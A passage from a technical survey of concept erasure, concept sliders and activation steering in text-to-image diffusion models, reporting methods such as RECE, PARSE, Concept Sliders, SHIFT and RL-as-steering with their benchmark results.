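An edited matrix can still produce the old output if it receives a different input. In the two-dimensional example, the vector (5.56, 0) gives (1, 0), because 0.18 × 5.56 is about 1. A user can't simply stretch a text vector by typing, but some other prompt may produce a vector that works. Gong, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Reliable and Efficient Concept Erasure of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, look for such vectors and erase them too. Their method, RECE, works as follows:

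1. Erase the concept c with UCE.
2. Find the vector c′ that minimises ‖Wc′ − W₀c‖², summed over all the key and value matrices, plus a penalty λ‖c′‖². This problem also has a closed-form solution.
3. Erase c′ with UCE's formula and go back to step 2.

The penalty keeps c′ short, because erasing c′ without the penalty badly damaged unrelated pictures. After UCE erased nudity, the prompt "nudity" produced landscapes and other unrelated images, but c′ brought the nudity back. Newly derived vectors stopped bringing it back only after three rounds of erasure.

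On the I2P prompts, a detector found 646 exposed body parts in the original model's images, 186 after UCE and 66 after RECE. RECE took 3.4 seconds, compared with 1.2 for UCE and just over an hour for ESD. It changed ordinary pictures slightly more than UCE, with an FID of 2.82 against the original model's images, compared with 1.82 for UCE. Three automated attacks succeeded an average of 48% of the time against RECE, down from 64% against UCE.

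RECE was less effective on male nudity, where the count fell from 56 to 10, than on female nudity, where it fell from 204 to 8. Gong and colleagues attribute this difference to the word "nudity". When they gave the original model that word as a prompt, the detector found 89 female body parts and one male one, so the vector they erased mostly represents nude women.

MACE, another method from 2024, aims to erase many concepts at once. *Concept Removal for Frontier Image Generative Models* (2026) describes it as training a separate LoRA for each of up to 100 concepts, then merging the LoRAs in a closed-form step. The separate training runs take a lot of compute. *A Comprehensive Survey on Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025) lists another method, EMCID, that can make more than 1,000 edits at once.

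### Protecting the neighbours

UCE's object test used very different things, such as chain saws and churches. Erasing one flower or one dog breed is harder, because the text vectors of similar things overlap more. *Neighbor-Aware Localized Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Shi, Dehghanpour Farashah and colleagues, 2026) tested this with two flowers and two dog breeds. The table shows the results in percent, averaged over the four erasures. The original model scores 100 in both columns.

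| Method | Erased class still recognised | Other classes still recognised |
|---|---|---|
| MACE | 2 | 50 |
| UCE | 9 | 56 |
| ESD-x | 12 | 62 |
| RECE | 0 | 67 |
| NLCE | 7 | 80 |

NLCE, Shi and colleagues' own method, automatically searches for concepts related to the one being erased. It weakens the erased concept's directions in the key and value matrices, then restores part of what the related concepts share with those directions. During sampling, it also finds the parts of the image that still attend to the erased concept and sets the network's features there to zero. Anyone with the code could switch off this last step, just as they could remove a negative prompt.

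Zhang and colleagues require exact preservation. They allow only changes ΔW for which ΔW·cⱼ = 0 for every preserved vector cⱼ, and erase as completely as possible within that limit. In the two-dimensional example, preserving both vectors leaves no permissible change. Preserving only (0.6, 0.8) gives a matrix with rows (0, 0.75) and (0, 1), which deletes (1, 0) completely and leaves (0.6, 0.8) untouched. The interference now affects (0, 1), which is no longer on the preserved list and becomes (0.75, 1).

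In tests on the ten objects, the erased object was still recognised 0.8% of the time, and accuracy on the other classes fell by 2.4 percentage points, compared with 6.7 for UCE. Preservation was imperfect because the text encoder adds information about each token's position and mixes tokens together, so the vectors in a real prompt differ from the listed ones. FLUX mixes text and image inside its attention layers, so Zhang and colleagues edited the text encoders' embedding layers instead. This reduced recognition of the erased object from 90.6% to 1.0%, while UCE applied in the same place reduced it to 23.9%.

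Saha and colleagues focus on choosing the lists. Their method, PARSE, computes the guidance difference ε(x, c) − ε(x) for each word in the text encoder's vocabulary and selects words that steer the image in nearly the same way as the target. A check on sample images then removes words that are only related, such as "fruit" when the target is "apple". PARSE deletes the remaining directions from the cross-attention values, except for any part shared with the concepts to keep. Like RECE, it then searches for vectors that bring the concept back.

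Direct requests for nudity succeeded 2.1% of the time with PARSE, 5.7% with RECE and 23.4% with UCE. An attack that optimises a text vector succeeded 3.4% of the time against PARSE, 47% against RECE and 71% against UCE. That attack closely resembles the search PARSE runs while editing, so the comparison probably favours PARSE. PARSE also loses most of the speed of a formula, taking about 11 minutes per erasure after nearly five hours of one-time preparation for each model.

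Fine-tuning has become much faster. *TEA* (Farashah, Shi and colleagues, 2026) trains only the text encoder, until a second network can no longer distinguish prompts that contain the concept from similar prompts without it. This takes seconds and also works on Stable Diffusion 3.5, which has no separate cross-attention layers for UCE to edit.

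## Low-rank sliders for adjusting a concept

Many users want more or less of a concept, such as a slightly older face or worse weather, rather than its removal. Prompts are poorly suited to this because changing a single word often changes the whole composition, and degrees are hard to put into words. In *Concept Sliders*, Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues (2023) train a small LoRA for each attribute and let the user set its strength while generating. Several of them had also worked on ESD, and another, Tingrui Zhou, had released a low-rank version of ESD with adjustable strength. A slider doesn't protect against misuse, because it leaves the original weights intact and anyone can detach it.

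### A target with two opposites

A text slider needs three prompts. For age, the target might be "person", the plus prompt "old person" and the minus prompt "young person". Training aims for a model whose images for the target prompt follow

p(x|target) · [p(plus|x) / p(minus|x)]^η

up to a constant, where η again sets the strength. Bayes' rule applies as in ESD, except that p(x) now cancels in the ratio. The gradient of the logarithm is therefore

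∇ log p(x|target) + η · [∇ log p(x|plus) − ∇ log p(x|minus)]

Writing each score as a noise prediction gives the training target:

ε(x, target) + η · [ε(x, plus) − ε(x, minus)]

If the frozen model predicts 0.3 for "person", 0.5 for "old person" and 0.1 for "young person", the target at η = 1 is 0.3 + (0.5 − 0.1) = 0.7. Training otherwise works as in ESD, except that it adjusts only the LoRA.

One pair of prompts often brings in unwanted attributes. If the model tends to draw old people as white men, the difference between "old person" and "young person" also points toward white men. Gandikota and colleagues therefore list attributes p to preserve, such as the names of races, and put each one on both sides:

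ε(x, target) + η · Σₚ [ε(x, plus and p) − ε(x, minus and p)]

Each difference now compares old and young people of the same race, so most of what the model associates with race cancels out. White used the same idea to fix the smile vector by balancing the groups before taking the means. The formula adds the differences without averaging them, so a longer list also makes the edit stronger unless η is smaller.

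### Directions from pairs of pictures

Some attributes, such as the exact shape of an eyebrow, are easier to show than to describe. For these, the user supplies pairs of images, A before the change and B after it. Training adds noise ε to both and minimises

‖ε₋(x_A) − ε‖² + ‖ε₊(x_B) − ε‖²

where ε₋ is the prediction with the LoRA applied negatively and ε₊ the prediction with it applied positively. This is ordinary diffusion training, except that the sign of the LoRA depends on the picture. Whatever A and B have in common must appear with both signs, so a change that reverses with the sign is of little use for learning it. The LoRA mostly learns the difference.

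An eye-size slider trained this way enlarged the average eye area 2.75 times, close to the change in its training pictures. Custom Diffusion and Textual Inversion, two methods for teaching a model new concepts from images, enlarged eyes less and changed the rest of the picture more. They also picked up blonde hair and blue eyes from the training faces.

The image pairs can come from another model. StyleGAN, a GAN trained on faces, has internal units that control features such as the width of the cheekbones or the distance between the eyes. Gandikota and colleagues turned one unit up and down, collected the resulting faces, and trained an image slider on them. The diffusion model learned the direction from these pictures alone. The sample images show the effect on other kinds of picture too, but there are no measurements of how faithfully it transfers.

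### Turning the dial

The slider's position is α, the LoRA's scaling factor. Raising α strengthens the edit without retraining, whereas strengthening an ESD edit requires training again with a larger η. A negative α reverses the edit, which works well for attributes with a natural opposite, such as expensive and cheap. For "glasses", making α more negative soon stops having any effect, because there are no glasses left to remove.

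Gandikota and colleagues keep α at zero for the first sampling steps and then switch the slider on. The early steps determine the layout of the picture, so a slider that acts from the start can change who is in it and where they stand. Starting later preserves more of the original image and allows larger values of α before the picture degrades, but it also weakens the edit. With sampling steps numbered from 1,000 down to 0, switching the slider on between steps 850 and 750 gave the best balance.

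### Strength and side effects

The comparison in the table used 2,500 images and an edit that made people older. The CLIP change is the rise in CLIP score for a prompt describing the edit. Image distance is the LPIPS distance from the unedited image, and interference is the share of images in which the person's race or gender changed. Prompt-to-Prompt edits an image by manipulating cross-attention, and "composition" adds the noise prediction for "old person" during sampling.

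| Method | CLIP change | Image distance | Interference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept Sliders | 3.93 | 0.06 | 0.10 |
| Without preservation terms | 3.39 | 0.17 | 0.36 |
| Without the low-rank limit | 3.18 | 0.23 | 0.19 |
| Prompt-to-Prompt | 1.10 | 0.15 | 0.33 |
| Composition | 3.14 | 0.13 | 0.38 |

Without the preservation terms, the slider changed race or gender about as often as Prompt-to-Prompt did. Much of the slider's advantage therefore comes from its list of races, whereas Prompt-to-Prompt had only the extra word "old". The low-rank limit matters more for keeping the rest of the picture the same.

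Sliders also produced a larger CLIP change than Prompt-to-Prompt for hair (5.59 against 3.45) and skies (1.56 against 0.43). For rust, the two were almost equal (7.60 against 7.67), but Prompt-to-Prompt changed the image nearly three times as much.

Sliders can also correct common faults. Stable Diffusion XL, a larger version of Stable Diffusion, often drew hands with missing or extra fingers. For a "fix hands" slider, the plus prompt described realistic hands with five fingers and the minus prompt described badly drawn ones. Raters found distorted hands in 62% of 150 ordinary images and in 22% of 150 images made with the slider. The study did not test whether putting the minus prompt's words in a negative prompt would work as well.

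Raters chose the picture made with a more general "repair" slider as the more realistic of two in 80.39% of 250 comparisons. FID, however, improved when the slider moved toward distortion. Gandikota and colleagues trust the raters over FID, which seems right for a question about visible flaws.

Several sliders can run together because their weight changes add up. Gandikota and colleagues combined up to 50 with no obvious loss of quality in sample pictures. The limitations they list include remaining interference, the need to choose by hand which attributes to preserve, and weaker edits when a slider is switched on late.

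### The same contrast inside a language model

A month before Concept Sliders, a team working on language models published low-rank representation adaptation (LoRRA), which Gandikota and colleagues cite. It also trains a LoRA from a contrast between two prompts. To make a model more honest, it works as follows:

1. Take an ordinary question and answer, and run the frozen model on them three times: as they are, with the instruction "Give a truthful answer", and with "Give an untruthful answer".
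2. Record the activations h at chosen layers.
3. Train a LoRA on the attention weights so that, without any instruction, the activations over the answer match h(plain) + η · [h(plus) − h(minus)].

LoRRA's target has the same form as the slider's, but it uses activations in place of noise predictions, so it lacks the slider's probabilistic interpretation. LoRRA sets targets for activations in the middle layers of the network, and only experiments can show whether the later layers turn those activations into the intended text.

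On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, LoRRA raised the accuracy of the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-2-Chat from 31.0% to 42.3%. Adding one fixed vector to the activations raised it to only 34.1%. Recomputing the contrast for every input raised it to 47.9%, but took more than three times as much computation because it needs extra passes at run time, which LoRRA avoids.

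### Sliders without training

With image models, too, the choice is between training once and computing the contrast for every image. *FreeSliders* (Ezra, Zisling and colleagues, 2025) skips the training and evaluates ε(x, target) + η · [ε(x, plus) − ε(x, minus)] during sampling. After the first few steps, which use only the target prompt, every step takes three passes through the unmodified model. Generating an image takes 9.5 seconds instead of 6.5, but a new concept no longer needs 22 minutes of training.

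FreeSliders scored 3.56 overall on Stable Diffusion 1.4, averaged over ten concepts, compared with 3.11 for Concept Sliders. It covered a wider range of each concept and changed the original picture less (an image distance of 0.018 against 0.062), but its slider steps were slightly less even. Ezra and colleagues devised this score, which combines these three properties but does not count changes of race or gender. The FreeSliders formula they use has no terms to preserve race or gender, and adding them for five races would take eleven passes per denoising step.

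FreeSliders looks a lot like the composition baseline, which did worse than trained sliders in the earlier tests. One difference is that the baseline added a prediction for "old person" without subtracting one for "young person".

Ezra and colleagues also object to the CLIP change as a measure, because a slider can score well even if the image changes abruptly at one setting and barely changes at others. The useful range of α also differs between concepts. To address both problems, they generate 390 test images, find the point beyond which a stronger setting mostly damages the picture, and respace the settings so that the concept grows evenly. This takes 31 minutes per concept, longer than training a slider. Both scores above include this procedure; without it, FreeSliders scored 3.04 and Concept Sliders 2.26.

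Another group's comparison favours training. *TADA! Tuning Audio Diffusion Models through Activation Steering* (Staniszewski, Zaleska and colleagues, 2026) adapted both methods to Ace-Step, a music-generation model, and measured how much of a concept each could add for a given change to the rest of the track. With one automatic judge, Concept Sliders scored 0.086 and FreeSliders 0.079, a difference within the margin of error. With another judge, they scored 0.067 and 0.049.

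Staniszewski and colleagues also found that two of Ace-Step's 24 cross-attention layers controlled most musical concepts. Restricting a steering vector to those two layers raised its score by about 40%, to 0.104 with the first judge, which is above the score for Concept Sliders. The same restriction lowered the Concept Sliders score by 21 to 25%. Staniszewski and colleagues suggest that a slider adds new mechanisms to the model, while a steering vector uses existing ones. A LoRA in two layers may also be too small.

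### Finding directions without naming them

All these methods require someone to name the attribute or show examples of it. Gandikota, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *SliderSpace*, start from a single prompt, such as "picture of a monster", and look for the main ways in which the model's pictures of it vary:

1. Generate about 5,000 images from the prompt with different random noise.
2. Convert each into a vector with CLIP's image encoder, and use principal component analysis to find the directions along which the vectors vary most. These directions are at right angles to one another.
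3. Train one LoRA per direction, so that switching it on moves the image's CLIP vector that way.

The method finds 64 directions in under two hours on one processor. The directions have no names, so Gandikota and colleagues had a language model label them from before-and-after pictures. The method still depends partly on human categories, because CLIP determines which differences count and its training data shape what it can distinguish.

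The main tests used a distilled version of Stable Diffusion XL, which needs only four steps but tends to draw similar pictures for the same prompt. People judged its images more diverse with three random sliders switched on per image than without sliders in 72.4% of comparisons. With 64 general-purpose sliders, the FID on everyday captions improved from 15.52 to 12.12, close to the undistilled model's 11.72, which suggests that the distilled model could still produce much of the variety it had seemed to lose.

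Gandikota and colleagues also explored artistic styles by decomposing the prompt "artwork in the style of a famous artist". They compared the results with images generated using the names of 4,388 artists, a list enthusiasts had compiled by hand. Ten discovered directions matched this reference set as closely as 64 Concept Sliders trained on chosen styles. In a blind comparison, people found the discovered styles about as diverse as those made with real names (54% of votes) and more useful (63%). Blocking artists' names would not stop such sliders, because the prompt contains no name, although a slider does not necessarily correspond to any particular artist.

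### One slider for every instruction

Newer editing models, such as FLUX.1 Kontext, take a picture and a written instruction like "make her laugh". They normally apply the instruction at one fixed strength. *SliderEdit* (Zarei, Basu and colleagues, 2025) makes the strength adjustable with a single LoRA that works for any instruction. During training, the adapted model receives the full prompt and learns to match the frozen model's prediction for the prompt without that instruction, so the LoRA learns to ignore instructions. At α = 1 the LoRA suppresses the edit, at α = 0 the edit appears in full, and below zero the edit is exaggerated.

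Training covers only the two ends of this range, and the output can change erratically between them. Zarei, Nag and colleagues (2026) explain in *SliderEdit++* that scaling a LoRA changes many layers at once and their effects compound, whereas blending two finished predictions moves in a straight line from one to the other. For example, if two layers each multiply their input by 1 + α, together they multiply it by 1, 2.25 and 4 at α = 0, 0.5 and 1. A straight line from 1 to 4 would give 2.5 at the halfway point. The difference can be far larger in a deep network with nonlinear layers, and a hair colour may change suddenly instead of gradually.

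The remedy is to pick two random slider settings during training and penalise the model if its prediction at the midpoint differs from the average of its predictions at those two settings. A similar penalty applies to the visible content of the image, and a third keeps the LoRA's weights from growing so large that the slider turns the concept on or off instead of adjusting it gradually. Together, these changes raised the overall score on the paper's own benchmark by 18.5% over the strongest rival. The method also ran 3 to 20 times faster, but the speedup came from using a base model with fewer steps.

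*UniSlider* (Serrano-Lozano, Ceylan and colleagues, 2026) trains a slider directly on how different the pictures look. If the full edit lies at a distance of 0.4 from the original, the half setting should lie 0.2 from each. Since one LoRA can't achieve this for every picture, the method also respaces the settings at run time. In a study with 25 people and 881 comparisons, UniSlider won an estimated 82.7% of the time, against 61.4% for the runner-up and 42.2% for SliderEdit. Respacing SliderEdit's settings made its steps more even, but a measure of how often the edit partly reverses as the setting increases rose by 34%. Respacing alone therefore doesn't fix a slider with such reversals, which weakens the case for Ezra and colleagues' remedy in those cases.

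Even a smooth dial may not work in both directions. Golenderov, Mazyar and colleagues (2026), in *LoRA Direction Extraction for Controllable Light Toggling in FLUX.1 Kontext*, trained a LoRA to switch on lamps in pictures of rooms, using about 320 pairs of images. They run the model on the same noisy image with the LoRA at +s and at −s, and define its direction as

Δ = [v(+s) − v(−s)] / 2s

where v is the predicted velocity. Training pushes the direction for "turn the light on" and the direction for "turn it off" to be exact opposites. Yet to switch a lamp off at run time, they use a second LoRA with its own training, because glare hides details that the model then has to reconstruct.

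The two adapters narrowly beat the best rival, LightLab, on a combined score (0.608 against 0.591 for switching on, and 0.531 against 0.518 for switching off). The percentages in the results suggest only about 13 and 16 test images, so these leads are weak evidence that the adapters are better. Golenderov and colleagues also didn't test the first LoRA at a negative setting, which would have shown whether switching off needs its own adapter.

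## Steering vectors inside image models

Sliders slightly change a model's weights, whereas steering vectors leave them unchanged. Researchers tried steering vectors on image models in October 2022, ten months before Turner and colleagues published Activation Addition for language models.

### The U-Net's middle layer

Kwon, Jeong and Uh (2022), in *Diffusion Models Already Have a Semantic Latent Space*, add a shift Δh to the activations h in the middle of the U-Net, where the grid is coarsest. They call the space of these activations h-space. The models they used take no prompt, and each generates only one kind of picture, such as faces, dogs or churches.

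Training finds the shift for "smiling" by using CLIP's vectors to compare the change from the original picture to the edited one with the change from the text "face" to the text "smiling face". It makes the two changes point the same way and penalises any other change to the picture.

Kwon and colleagues also modify the sampler. A sampler that adds no fresh noise uses the noise prediction twice at each step. It subtracts the predicted noise to estimate the finished picture, then adds most of it back to get the input for the next step, so a shift in the prediction largely cancels out. For example, if ᾱ rises from 0.50 to 0.51 in one step, raising the noise prediction by 1 lowers the picture estimate's contribution to the next input by 0.714 and raises the contribution of the noise added back by 0.700, a net change of only −0.014. The modified sampler uses the shifted prediction to estimate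 the picture and the original prediction for the noise added back, which makes the effect in this example about 50 times as large.

They present the cancellation as a reason simpler shifts fail. This seems too strong, because small changes add up over many steps, and classifier-free guidance shifts both terms with an obvious effect. In *Discovering Interpretable Directions in the Semantic Latent Space of Diffusion Models* (2023), Haas and colleagues dropped the modified sampler, which needs two passes per step, and got very similar edits just by adjusting the size of the shift.

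Kwon and colleagues report that h-space is roughly linear. They found that the same Δh makes different faces smile, that scaling it changes the smile gradually, and that a negative multiple reverses the edit even though they never trained for that. Adding the shifts for two attributes changes both, and roughly the same shift works at every denoising step. When they instead optimised a shift of the noise prediction on one face and applied it to others, the shift distorted those faces.

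The evidence for a single fixed vector is weaker than this list suggests. In nearly all the experiments, a small network computes Δh from the current activations and the step number, so the shift can differ from face to face. In a survey of 80 people, the edits won 95% of comparisons on ordinary facial attributes against DiffusionCLIP, which fine-tunes the whole model. The survey is good evidence that the edits look right, but little evidence that one vector would work for all faces.

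*Unsupervised Discovery of Semantic Latent Directions in Diffusion Models* (2023) looks for directions in h-space separately for each image. Directions from different images overlap a lot, so averaging them gives global directions. These are only approximations, because an average can point outside the set of directions available near a particular image.

### Concept Algebra

Wang, Gui and colleagues (2023), in *Concept Algebra for (Score-Based) Text-Controlled Generative Models*, look for linear structure in the output of a text-to-image model instead of in its inner layers. They call style and content causally separable when one part of a picture depends only on its style, another only on its content, and the rest on neither. The probability of the picture is then a product, so its logarithm is a sum, and so is the score, with one term for style and one for content. This linear structure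 follows from probability theory and doesn't depend on the network's architecture.

To change one concept and leave the others alone, the method works as follows:

1. Write prompts that differ only in the concept, such as "a man" and "a woman", or "a mathematician" in several styles.
2. At each denoising step, run the model on all of them and subtract the first noise prediction from the others. The differences span the concept's subspace. A concept with L possible values needs at most L − 1 dimensions.
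3. Remove the part of the user's prediction that lies in this subspace, and put in the corresponding part of the prediction for a new prompt.

With P for the projection onto the subspace, the edited prediction is

ε(x, original) − P · ε(x, original) + P · ε(x, new)

Suppose the first of two coordinates carries the style. If the original prediction is (0.3, 0.5) and the new one is (−0.2, 0.9), the result is (−0.2, 0.5). Methods that add the whole prediction for a style prompt would also change the second coordinate.

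Wang and colleagues tested Concept Algebra on 49 unlikely combinations of style and content, such as a nuclear power plant in a Baroque painting. Ten raters judged which image best matched both. They chose the image from Concept Algebra 48% of the time, the one from adding whole predictions 16%, and the one from prompting for the combination directly 16%. In the remaining 20%, they found every image bad.

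The theory also predicts where the method will fail. Male deer have antlers and men do not, so no part of a picture shows an animal's sex independently of its species. As predicted, the method failed when Wang and colleagues tried to edit sex across deer and humans.

The subspace is different for every noisy image, so this method is very different from adding one stored vector. Even a concept with two values takes five passes through the network at each step. Wang and colleagues acknowledge the extra computation and suggest that working in the bottleneck layer could reduce it.

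### One procedure for text and images

*Controlling Language and Diffusion Models by Transporting Activations* (Rodriguez, Blaas and colleagues, 2024) applies one procedure, Activation Transport, to both language models and image models. The paper starts from the premise that adding the difference between two average activations can push activations to values that rarely occur in the model.

Take one number inside the network, and record its values on two sets of prompts, for example toxic and harmless ones. Say the values are 0, 2 and 4 on the first set and 5, 6 and 7 on the second. The averages differ by 4, so an ordinary steering vector adds 4 and gives 4, 6 and 8. This has the right average but twice the right spread. Activation Transport sorts both lists, pairs the smallest value with the smallest and so on, and fits a straight line through the pairs:

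a → ωa + β

Here ω = 0.5 and β = 5, which maps 0, 2 and 4 exactly onto 5, 6 and 7. The pairing comes from optimal transport, the mathematics of turning one distribution into another with the least total movement. Setting ω = 1 gives ordinary steering.

A strength λ blends the old value, a, with the new one, ωa + β, to give (1 − λ)a + λ(ωa + β). At λ = 1 the activations should match the target set, so the useful range of λ is 0 to 1 for every concept. Turner and colleagues, by contrast, had to search for a suitable coefficient.

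Rodriguez and colleagues used the method on language models to reduce toxic text, make answers more truthful and bring in chosen topics. On image models, they used it to control style and to keep out objects that the prompt names as unwanted. They found that it worked well on both. The method's main simplification is to treat each number in a layer separately, ignoring how the numbers vary together. The maps also depend entirely on the example prompts.

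LinEAS, a 2025 follow-up by several of the same researchers, fits the maps for all layers at once. Its training loss compares whole distributions of activations, and it needs only a small number of unpaired examples. It reduced toxicity in language models more than similar methods did, and it added and removed concepts in single-step image models better than other steering methods.

### Text-stream vectors in FLUX

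An earlier method, CASteer, added its vectors to cross-attention layers, which FLUX lacks. Konovalova, Idrisov and Alanov (2026), in *SHIFT*, instead steer the text stream in FLUX's first 19 blocks, where text and image tokens meet only in joint attention:

1. Write pairs of prompts with and without the concept, such as "a girl on a beach" and "a girl on a beach, nudity". They use 135 pairs for nudity and 20 for an object.
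2. Run the model on each prompt for one denoising step, and record the text tokens after every block.
3. Average the differences, which gives one vector for each token position in each block, and scale each vector to length 1.
4. While generating, subtract a multiple of these vectors at every step. Adding them brings the concept in instead.

They chose the state after the block because a block adds an update to its input. If they corrected only the update, the concept would remain in the input and therefore in the sum.

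SHIFT uses fixed directions, but the multiple it applies depends on the prompt. The multiple is proportional to the similarity between the CLIP vectors of the prompt and the concept, up to a cap. It is also proportional to p/(1 − p), where p is a linear classifier's estimate of the probability that the concept is present in the activations. This factor is 1 when p is 0.5 and 9 when p is 0.9. The steering switches off on unrelated prompts.

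The table shows how many exposed body parts a detector found in images generated from the I2P prompts. The figures for the other methods on the Dev model come from the EraseAnything paper.

| Method | FLUX.1 Schnell | FLUX.1 Dev |
|---|---|---|
| None | 612 | 605 |
| ESD | 426 | 506 |
| EraseAnything | 408 | 199 |
| UCE | 364 | 173 |
| Concept Ablation | 342 | 344 |
| SHIFT | 105 | 152 |

The lead is large on Schnell but fairly small on Dev. On Schnell, the FID on everyday captions rose only from 31.63 to 31.91. Vectors computed on Schnell worked almost as well on Dev (156 detections) as Dev's own, even though Schnell is a distilled model that generates in four steps instead of 28. Making the vectors and classifiers for a concept takes 8 to 16 minutes, compared with 48 minutes for EraseAnything.

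Small objects were harder to remove. At the strongest setting tested, glasses still appeared in 52% of images, down from 93%, and hats in 48%, down from 90%. Konovalova and colleagues also suppressed seven kinds of inappropriate content at once by adding their vectors together, which cut the share of flagged images from 40.6% to 14.0%.

As in h-space, one vector worked for all the denoising steps. On Schnell, this may be because the vector has most of its effect in the early steps. Konovalova and colleagues cite an analysis in which the text stream's share of the influence on the image fell from 89.9% at the first step to 5.4% at the fourth.

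They recommend SHIFT for hosted services, since the concept stays in the weights.

### Sparse autoencoders

The methods so far need someone to choose the concept before computing its direction. A sparse autoencoder first learns a large set of directions from the model's activations, and researchers then work out what each one stands for. It is a small network that rewrites an activation vector h as

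h ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …

where b is a constant, the d's are thousands of learned directions, and training keeps all but a few of the strengths f at zero for any given input. The hope is that a direction which is active so rarely will correspond to something a person can recognise.

A concept can be removed by finding the directions that are active mainly when it is present and lowering their strengths during generation. SAeuron (Cywiński and Deja, 2025) does this with a single autoencoder trained on activations from many denoising steps. It removed styles, objects and nudity, sometimes several concepts at once.

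Changing the strength of direction dᵢ from fᵢ to zero adds −fᵢdᵢ to the activations. This is a steering vector whose size depends on the input and is zero when the concept is absent. SHIFT needs a text comparison and a classifier to get a similar effect. Using an autoencoder, however, requires training it and identifying the right directions, and a concept may be spread over several of them. *CASL* (2026), which also uses sparse features, still includes Kwon and colleagues' h-space method among its baselines.

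### Reinforcement learning as a constant shift

Developers now often improve image models with reinforcement learning, which *FlowErase-RL* used to erase concepts. The model is trained to raise a score, called the reward, which may measure whether a requested phrase is legible, whether the right objects appear, or how much people would like the picture. The training usually changes the weights through a LoRA. Since every prompt asks for different words and objects, one would expect each to need a different correction.

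In *RL Post-Training in Diffusion Transformers Is Activation Steering*, Meral, Oktay and colleagues (2026) froze the original model and added the same vectors to its activations for every prompt, token and sample of starting noise. They found that this produced most of the improvement from RL post-training.

On Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, each of 47 block outputs (counting the text and image streams separately) has its own vector of 1,536 numbers. The passes with and without the prompt have separate sets of vectors, as do the earlier and later halves of the denoising steps. The total is 47 × 1,536 × 2 × 2 = 288,768 numbers, compared with 18.8 million in the LoRA trained with reinforcement learning.

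To find the vectors, they take finished images from the trained model and add noise to them again. They then adjust the vectors until the frozen model's velocity prediction on the noisy images matches the trained model's as closely as possible. This process doesn't use the reward. Fitting the text-rendering vectors with only 64 different prompts gave about the same gain as using 10,000.

Most steering methods instead measure how the trained model's activations differ from the original's and add the average difference. The table shows the percentage of the reward gain that each approach recovered. PickScore and HPSv2.1 are models that predict human preferences.

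| Model | Reward | Averaged vectors | Fitted vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | Text rendering | 21.5 | 94.4 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | Correct objects | 12.2 | 95.9 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | PickScore | 61.0 | 90.8 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | PickScore, no penalty for drifting from the original | 70.8 | 95.2 |
| FLUX.1 Dev | PickScore | 64.7 | 90.0 |
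| FLUX.1 Dev | HPSv2.1 | 79.0 | 96.3 |

On two video models, the fitted vectors recovered 89.8% and 111.9%.

Averaging fails for different reasons on different tasks. For PickScore, the averaged vectors point in nearly the right direction but are too short, and lengthening them recovers much of the difference. For text rendering, they point in the wrong direction. When Meral and colleagues removed the component of the fitted vectors along the averaged ones, the remainder still produced 96% of the gain. Averaging gives the typical change in activations, which is not necessarily the change that makes letters legible.

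Reinforcement learning that trained only the vectors gave 104.6% of the original gain on text rendering and 103.6% on PickScore. In a user study, 25 raters preferred the steered images to the original model's in 60 to 65% of comparisons, and showed no clear preference between the steered images and the fully trained models' images.

To test whether any small change to a network would look like a constant shift, Meral and colleagues replaced the LoRA's trained values with random ones, scaled to change the output by about as much. Fitted vectors removed 33 to 44% of the mismatch in predicted velocity for the random changes, and 69 to 87% for the trained ones. The vectors also reproduced side effects. For example, the PickScore model's images had 55% of the original model's colour variation, and the steered model's had 54%.

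The vectors recovered 94% of a reward but did not fully reproduce the model. On text rendering, they closed only 69% of the gap in predicted velocity, so the two models differ in ways that the reward doesn't measure.

The result also depends on what the training teaches. DreamBooth fine-tunes a model on a few pictures of a new subject. For six invented people, fitted vectors recovered 68 to 83% of the gain in facial likeness, while a LoRA with the same number of parameters recovered 81 to 91%. Images made with the vectors matched a person's general look but showed someone else's face. After reinforcement learning, a LoRA of that size had no detectable advantage over the vectors on any of the image models tested. Meral and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning mostly steers a model toward things it can already do, whereas it has to learn a new face. Their reinforcement learning tests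 cover only policy-gradient methods, so other kinds of reward training could behave differently.

### How one vector can suit every prompt

The vectors contain no information about the prompt, so the frozen network has to supply it. Joint attention shows how this can happen. Each image token divides its attention between text tokens and image tokens. Call the share that goes to text m. If steering adds the same vector δ to the key of every text token, then for an image token with query q the ratio m/(1 − m) becomes

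m/(1 − m) · exp(q·δ/√d)

where d is the length of the query. Take two image tokens that each give 20% of their attention to the text. If q·δ/√d is 1 for the first, its share rises to about 40%. If it is −1 for the second, its share falls to about 8%. The same vector has made one patch of the picture follow the prompt more closely and the other less. What the first patch reads from the text depends on the user's words, which might be "OPEN" on one occasion and "CLOSED" on another.

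This would not work in an ordinary cross-attention layer, such as those in the first versions of Stable Diffusion. Image tokens in such a layer attend only to text tokens, so adding δ to every key multiplies all of an image token's attention weights by the same factor, which the softmax cancels. Adding a constant to every value adds the same constant to every image token, though later layers could still turn it into something that varies with the prompt.

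The formula is a simplification, because Stable Diffusion 3.5 normalises the activations between the steered block and the next layer's keys, which makes the shift differ somewhat between tokens. But an experiment by Meral and colleagues supports the explanation. They ran the steered model as usual, except that image tokens attended to the text keys and values of the unsteered model. This left only 20.5% of the gain on text rendering and 10.5% of the gain on PickScore. The same substitution in the fully trained models left 26.4% and 24.5%, so reinforcement learning also seems to act mostly through the text keys and values.

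### Curved paths between attributes

A month earlier, Butt, Skierś and colleagues (2026) argued in *Beyond the Linear Representation Hypothesis* that straight-line steering misrepresents many visual concepts. The linear representation hypothesis holds that a network represents each concept as a direction in its activations. They tested this hypothesis on attributes with a natural order. For hair, they prompted FLUX.1 for straight, slightly wavy, wavy, curly and coily hair, using the same starting noise each time, and recorded what one block added to the image tokens.

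The three middle settings for curliness did not lie on the straight line between the two ends, and the same was true of every concept tested. On a scale where 0 means exactly on the line through the endpoints and 1 means at right angles to it, the middle settings always scored above 0.4 and usually above 0.7.

A straight steering vector also produced poor images at intermediate strengths. As the strength increased, hair stayed straight for a while and then suddenly curled, and a young face suddenly became old.

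Butt and colleagues replace the line with a curve. Their method, KANSteer, learns a function e that gives each activation x a position on the curve, and a function γ that gives the activation at each position. To move by α, it adds

γ(e(x) + α) − γ(e(x))

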